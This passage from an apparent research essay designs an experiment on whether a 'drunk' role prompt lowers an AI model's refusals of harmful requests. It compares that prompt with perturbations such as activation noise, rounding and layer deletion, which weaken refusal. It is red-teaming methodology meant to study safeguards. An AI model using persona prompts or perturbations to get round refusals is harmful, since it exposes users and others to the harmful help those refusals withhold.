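| Refusals fall but only degenerate output rises | Neither account | The perturbation was too strong |

Several of these results could occur together. Permission might account for most of a drunk persona's effect, and the careful drunk might still comply more often than the default assistant. The difference between those two compliance rates would then be an upper limit on the effect that permission can't explain. Testing a reminder to refuse in a prompt with no role would help to interpret that difference.

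The test also has to give the careful drunk role, with its rule against harmful help, to a model that the experimenter has perturbed enough to weaken refusal. If the rule works as well there as in the unperturbed model, obedience to it is poor evidence that the drunk persona leaves refusal intact.

### Objections to the analogy

Language models have no equivalent of alcohol, which is a single substance with a measurable dose. Adding noise to activations, introducing rounding errors and deleting layers have different effects, and there is no particular reason to call any one of them drunkenness, though researchers sometimes describe adding noise as getting the model drunk.

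The test can't show that a drunk persona puts a model into the state that alcohol would, because no such state exists. But the comparison only requires a way to impair the model without telling it anything about drinking. Trying several kinds of perturbation would show whether the result depends on which one is used. If none had any effect, the conclusion would apply only to those tested. A perturbation that earlier research has shown to weaken refusal could be used to check that the test can detect impairment, as long as the role could still add to its effect.

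What a model is told and what is done to it can be treated as separate factors, even though a role prompt also changes the model internally. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for separating them. There are only countably many possible prompts, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another. Even if a vector were chosen to force a match at one word, the activations would almost surely diverge at the next.

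An exact match is a strict standard, because two sets of activations can differ slightly and still lead to the same reply. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, so Mishra and colleagues also tried to reproduce steered activations in three models, by working backwards to the nearest words and by filling the prompt with examples. Neither method came close to matching them. This result is compatible with Zhu and Zhu's finding that a vector can replace a word in the prompt, because that finding concerns a single attention head and a vector built for that purpose.

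The objection still holds for steering along a direction taken from drunken text, because that direction also encodes the story of being drunk. Random perturbations avoid this, so they are the better choice for the perturbed column.

Companies that keep their models' weights private usually let outsiders only send and receive text, so an outside researcher can fill only the unperturbed column. The researcher can still compare the drunk role with the control roles and test each role on harmless twins, but can't measure the interaction, for the same reason that an alcohol experiment without the anti-placebo cell can't.

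It would be risky to run the full test on an open model and assume that the result carries over to a closed one. Mishra and colleagues warn that producing a failure by steering doesn't show that a prompt could produce it too. Models also differ in how they respond to the same perturbation. The developer of a closed model could run the perturbed column itself, or let an auditor do so on its premises. The developer would need to publish only the rates for each cell, their uncertainty and the scores on harmless tasks, and could keep the perturbations, role prompts and harmful replies private.
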